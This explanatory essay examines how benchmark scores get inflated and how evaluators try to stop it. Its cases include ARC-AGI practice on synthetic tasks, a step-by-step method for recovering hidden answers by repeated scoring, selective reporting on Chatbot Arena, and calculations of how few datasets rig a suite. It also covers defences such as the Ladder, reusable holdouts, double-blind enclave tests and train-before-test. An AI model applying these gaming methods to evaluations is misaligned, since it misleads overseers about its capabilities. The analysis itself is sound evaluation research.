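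In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the public and private evaluation tasks follow the same distribution. Public scores therefore predict private scores well, but the public tasks are also good practice for the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a simple way to exploit this similarity. A developer asks a model to write more tasks of the same sort, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically and trains it on the reasoning that worked. After enough rounds, the model has practised on millions of tasks, and most private tasks are close to one of them.

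Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe that leading models have overfitted to both early versions of ARC, though they can't tell whether developers intended it. Their evidence is the written reasoning of one model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The task files represent colours as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but its reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as in the standard ARC colour code.

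The model had almost certainly seen ARC data. But hundreds of ARC tasks are public and meant for training, so the colour names don't show that the model was trained on synthetic lookalikes, or that such training raised its score. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how large the effect is.

The 2025 ARC Prize competition gives some indication that training on lookalike tasks helps. The winning team, NVARC, relied heavily on synthetic tasks and scored 24% on the private set with a model of only 4 billion parameters, while the runner-up scored 16.5%. NVARC also trained its model during the test on the examples that came with each task, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic tasks.

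ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must discover, without instructions, what each action does and how to win. Twenty-five games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing models through their developers' APIs, and 55 are fully private, for the competition. The private games are harder and were designed to share few mechanics with the public ones. Practice on imitations of the public games should therefore cover less of the private test.

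The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. They checked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game takes 100 lines to solve alone, the pair is too similar when one program of 100 lines or fewer solves both. Comparing games by how a program solves them, rather than by how they look, is the right way to find near-copies. But the threshold is lenient, because two games that shared half their code would need 150 lines together and would pass.

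Keeping the private games secret is still essential. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. Its official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games.

It is less clear how far other preparation carries over. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses (programs that manage a model's memory and tools) for three public games. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game it stayed at 0%. Neither game is among the three the Foundation names as targets, so the harness seems to have worked on one new game and failed on another. The Foundation, however, concludes that gains on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones.

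### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. At least two of the ten people who tried each game had solved it completely on their first attempt.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

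These percentages measure efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, its score is

(human baseline's moves / model's moves)²

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. The human baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many moves gets 25%. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and at that point the tester stops it. A total of 70.3% could mean finishing every level with 19% more moves than the baseline, or matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest.

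Tuning to the 25 public games can't explain much of the rise, because the private games work differently, but practice on other invented games might. A developer needs only the public format to generate many such games, and some would share mechanics with the private games by chance. The Foundation gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, and it tries to keep systems built for ARC-AGI-3 off the official leaderboard. These rules exclude specialised harnesses, but outsiders can't check for specialised training. There is also a small risk of a leak, because the semi-private games pass through a developer's servers whenever the Foundation tests that developer's models.

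Training can't explain the gap between 70.3% and 100%, because both runs used the same model. The adapted set-up may have removed an obstacle unrelated to the games, such as difficulty keeping track of earlier moves, or it may have supplied a strategy for playing them. Trying the same set-up on unrelated tasks would help distinguish these possibilities.

The scores show that models can now play unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. To find out how much practice contributed, a tester would need another kind of game, written after the developers froze their models, and a comparison between models with different amounts of practice.

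Making such games takes a lot of work. The Foundation set up its own game studio and found that thinking of ideas was often harder than programming them. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 people to produce the 135 in the finished benchmark. It paid each person $115 to $140 per session, which comes to between $56,000 and $68,000 if everyone came once. Running a leading model on the full test costs tens of thousands of dollars. Changing the kind of task also interrupts the record of progress, because ARC-AGI-2 counts solved tasks while ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves.

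### What repeated scoring reveals

The scores on a hidden test can reveal its answers even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows none of the answers may submit as many answer lists as it likes.

1. The developer submits 100 random lists. By chance, each scores slightly above or below 50%, with an average difference of 1.8 points.
2. It reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%. Each list is now right on about 51.8% of the questions.
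3. For each question, it takes the majority answer across the lists.

The combined list gets about 64% of the questions right. With 1,000 lists it gets 87%. In general, k lists and n questions give a score of about

Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The developer has learned nothing that would help with new questions, and on those it would still score 50%.

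Developers can get a similar effect without deliberately attacking a test, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites Llama 4 as an example. Before its launch, 27 private variants competed on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and only the top scorer's result became public.

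Choosing the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would raise the rating by an expected 45 Elo points if the variants had a median of 163 matches. A 45-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. With 3,464 votes per model, the expected gain from chance in the voting falls to 10 points. More votes therefore reduce the advantage of having many attempts but don't remove it.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* mentions two defences from 2015, one of which is the Ladder, proposed by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt for machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the previous best in the example is 50% and the margin is 5 points, only about one random list in 80 produces a new score. The attacker can no longer tell which of the other lists were slightly above average.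 An honest developer also gets no credit for a 3-point improvement until further gains bring the total past the margin.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed the reusable holdout, which uses an open set of items that the developer can examine freely and a second set that stays hidden. When the developer asks for a score, the tester compares the results on both sets. If they are close, the tester reports the score on the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If they differ by more than a threshold, the tester reports the hidden score with random noise added. The noise limits how much each answer reveals, so the tester can reuse the hidden set for many more queries.

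Both methods protect the particular items in a hidden test. Neither prevents a developer from practising on public items of the same kind.

### Private and double-blind tests

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares public and private benchmarks in a set of 60 text benchmarks, and finds that keeping the test data private made no meaningful difference to saturation. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that models have reached. Nearly half of the benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones showed more of it. If secrecy prevented inflated scores, private benchmarks might have stayed useful for longer than public ones.

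However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate, private or not, there is a 6% chance that none of the four would. Even if none had saturated, that would have been weak evidence in favour of private benchmarks.

The total also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate noise. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with its standard error, but they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. On a 400-question test where the top five models score from 86% to 90%, this raises the saturation index from 0.05 to 0.86 on a scale of 0 to 1. Using the full number of questions ranks the benchmarks similarly (correlation 0.92), but only 18% stay in the same one of five saturation categories.

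If private benchmarks do saturate as fast as public ones, models may have become better at the tasks, which would bring scores together on any benchmark. Developers may also have practised on public items of the same kind, as they could for ARC-AGI-2, or repeated scoring may have revealed something about the hidden items. Saturation can't show which explanation is right, because it measures how close the scores are, not whether they are inflated.

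Some private tests also aren't fully hidden from developers. An evaluator who tests a model through an API has to send the questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. The developer can instead give the evaluator the model, as in NIST's programme, but few developers will do that with their most valuable models.

Double-blind evaluation avoids both problems. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even its owner can't read it:

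1. One side starts the enclave, and its chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions.
4. Both sides review and approve the code. If one side hides part of its code, a program checks that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
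5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the two have agreed on.

If only the evaluator receives the scores, the developer can't learn about the questions from repeated tests either, at least until the evaluator publishes the scores.

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the aim as keeping outside testers' questions away from later models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserved prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of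 a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

AVERI still had to trust Google more than the full procedure requires. It accepted this because rewriting all of Google's code so that AVERI could inspect it, or a program could check it, would have taken too much engineering work. Google owned the model and ran the cloud service. It also provided the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge increases the trust placed in Google.

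The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost. The main expense is the time lawyers spend negotiating agreements and both sides spend reviewing code. The pilot ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models would need many linked enclaves.

A double-blind test keeps its questions out of future training data, so evaluators can reuse them, but it doesn't affect what a model has already practised. In the Anthropic experiments on fictional dilemmas, the model trained on similar dilemmas would have looked just as safe on a double-blind version of the test.

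### The same practice for every model

Testers can give every model the same training on the task before the evaluation, rather than try to prevent preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed this method, which they call train-before-test. The training should add little for models that have already practised the task and let the others catch up.

The earlier score formula shows how this can correct a ranking. Model A, from the earlier example, has an ability of 45% and rules for 30 of 40 templates. Model B has an ability of 65% but has never practised. The tester then teaches both models the same 30 rules.

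| | As released | After the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86% | 86% |
| Model B | 65% | 91% |

Model B now correctly ranks first, but its 20-point lead in ability has become a 5-point lead in score. The tester would need about seven times as many items to detect the smaller difference with the same confidence.

The practice material can also affect the result. In the original method, models learn from worked examples. When Wang and Heckel tried four sets of these on one small mathematics model, its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. Their own reinforcement-learning method starts from a single solved problem, and changing that problem altered the score by less than a point.

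After this practice, models' rankings on different benchmarks agreed more closely. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91, as expected if differences in familiarity had been distorting the rankings.

The same practice nearly erased the 27-point lead of the fine-tuned Qwen models and narrowed the gap between the original Llama 3.2 3B and a version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning had apparently raised the MATH-500 score from 0.6% to 50%. After practice, the original scored 40.5% and the fine-tuned version 46.3%, so the lead shrank from 49 points to 6. The original's 0.6% probably reflects trouble with the format more than an inability to do mathematics.

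Wang and Heckel take the lasting lead of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's output, as evidence that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself. The teacher's solutions may instead have contained methods for these problems that the other models couldn't discover in a short period of practice, since equal practice may not leave every model with the same rules.

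The practice can also go wrong, because it rewards a model's most frequent answer whether or not that answer is correct. When Wang and Heckel skipped the solved problem on a medical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. The method also doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs may look different, which makes agreement a poor guide to correctness.

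For a model with 600 million parameters, a direct test on GSM8K took 19 minutes. Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long, and training on worked examples took 32 times as long. Both methods require permission to train the model, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

Train-before-test estimates how well a model could do after practice, not how well the released version does. That estimate may be useful to a researcher who is comparing training methods or checking whether a model could learn something dangerous. But a hospital that plans to use the released version without further training needs to know how often that version gets the diagnosis right.

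### Many benchmarks at once

A developer who prepares for one benchmark may be less willing to prepare for 50. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measures how much protection more datasets give by calculating the fewest a developer would have to train on to put a particular model first. The calculation assumes that training raises the model's score to 100% on those datasets and leaves its other scores unchanged.

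Suppose a suite has 57 datasets and ranks models by average score. The leader averages 80% and the developer's model 70%, so the developer needs 57 × 10 = 570 more points to catch up. Training on an average dataset adds 30 points, so 19 datasets are enough, or fewer if the developer starts with the ones where the model scores lowest.

The number of datasets needed also depends on how the suite combines its results. Under mean win rate, a model's score on each dataset is the share of models it equals or beats, so a large lead on one dataset counts no more than a small lead. The table gives the number for a typical (median) model.

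| How the suite ranks models | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of head-to-head comparisons | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Models near the top need to train on far fewer subjects to finish first. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the current leader, could rank first by average score after training on at most five subjects. Under mean win rate, only the current leader could.

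Finding the smallest set of datasets is computationally hard in general when a suite uses mean win rate, but this gives little protection in practice because ordinary optimisation software solved the problem exactly for both suites.

The estimates assume that training on one dataset doesn't help with another. Training on near-copies of MBPP raised HumanEval scores by 12 points, so one round of training may prepare a model for several related benchmarks. Fifty benchmarks that test ten skills might therefore offer little more protection than ten benchmarks. The estimates may also understate the protection, because real training seldom achieves a perfect score and can make a model worse at other tasks.

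Mean win rate has a disadvantage too, because a model's score can change when someone adds another model to the leaderboard, even if its own answers stay the same. HELM, the project whose MMLU results appear in the table, switched to average scores for one of its leaderboards in 2025, partly for this reason.

A wide suite can also help to detect selective preparation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a common scale for models and benchmarks to estimate each model's capability twice, first from prominent benchmarks that developers had probably optimised for and then from other benchmarks. The differences were not much larger than those from random splits, so the test provided no statistically significant evidence of gaming. This is some reassurance that developers weren't inflating scores on only the prominent benchmarks. But the test could miss gaming if developers had prepared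 for both groups, or if practice on one group had helped with the other, because both estimates would have risen together.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What becomes harder to predict | Comparability | Item quality | Labour and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar kinds of task | Which rules will help | Breaks the link with earlier scores | New designs need testing on people | High, and repeated for each new kind |
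| Hidden items | The particular items, but not their kind | Good while the set stays the same, but outsiders can't repeat the test | Fewer people can find mistakes | Moderate, with legal and code review for double-blind tests |
| Same practice for every model | Nothing | Better between models, but not with ordinary scores | Existing faults remain | More computing, and permission to train the model |
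| Many benchmarks | Nothing if all are public, though there is more to prepare for | Depends on how the suite combines scores | Faults in every benchmark carry over | Low if the benchmarks already exist |

A test works better when its items are both secret and of an unfamiliar kind. Developers can generate lookalikes of a new kind of task once it is public, and they can easily prepare for hidden items of a familiar kind. ARC-AGI-3 uses both secrecy and unfamiliarity, although its public games reveal the format.

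However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI was able to have independent engineers check the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and the engineers judged about a third of the tasks broken. A private benchmark with as many faults might go uncorrected for longer unless its owner paid for a similar review.

Equal practice conflicts with secrecy because the models need something to practise on. Wang and Heckel's split of MATH-500 suggests a compromise in which a tester could let every model practise on half of a hidden set, score them on the other half, then discard the trained copies. With a commercial model, this would require the developer's cooperation or an enclave that allowed training as well as testing.
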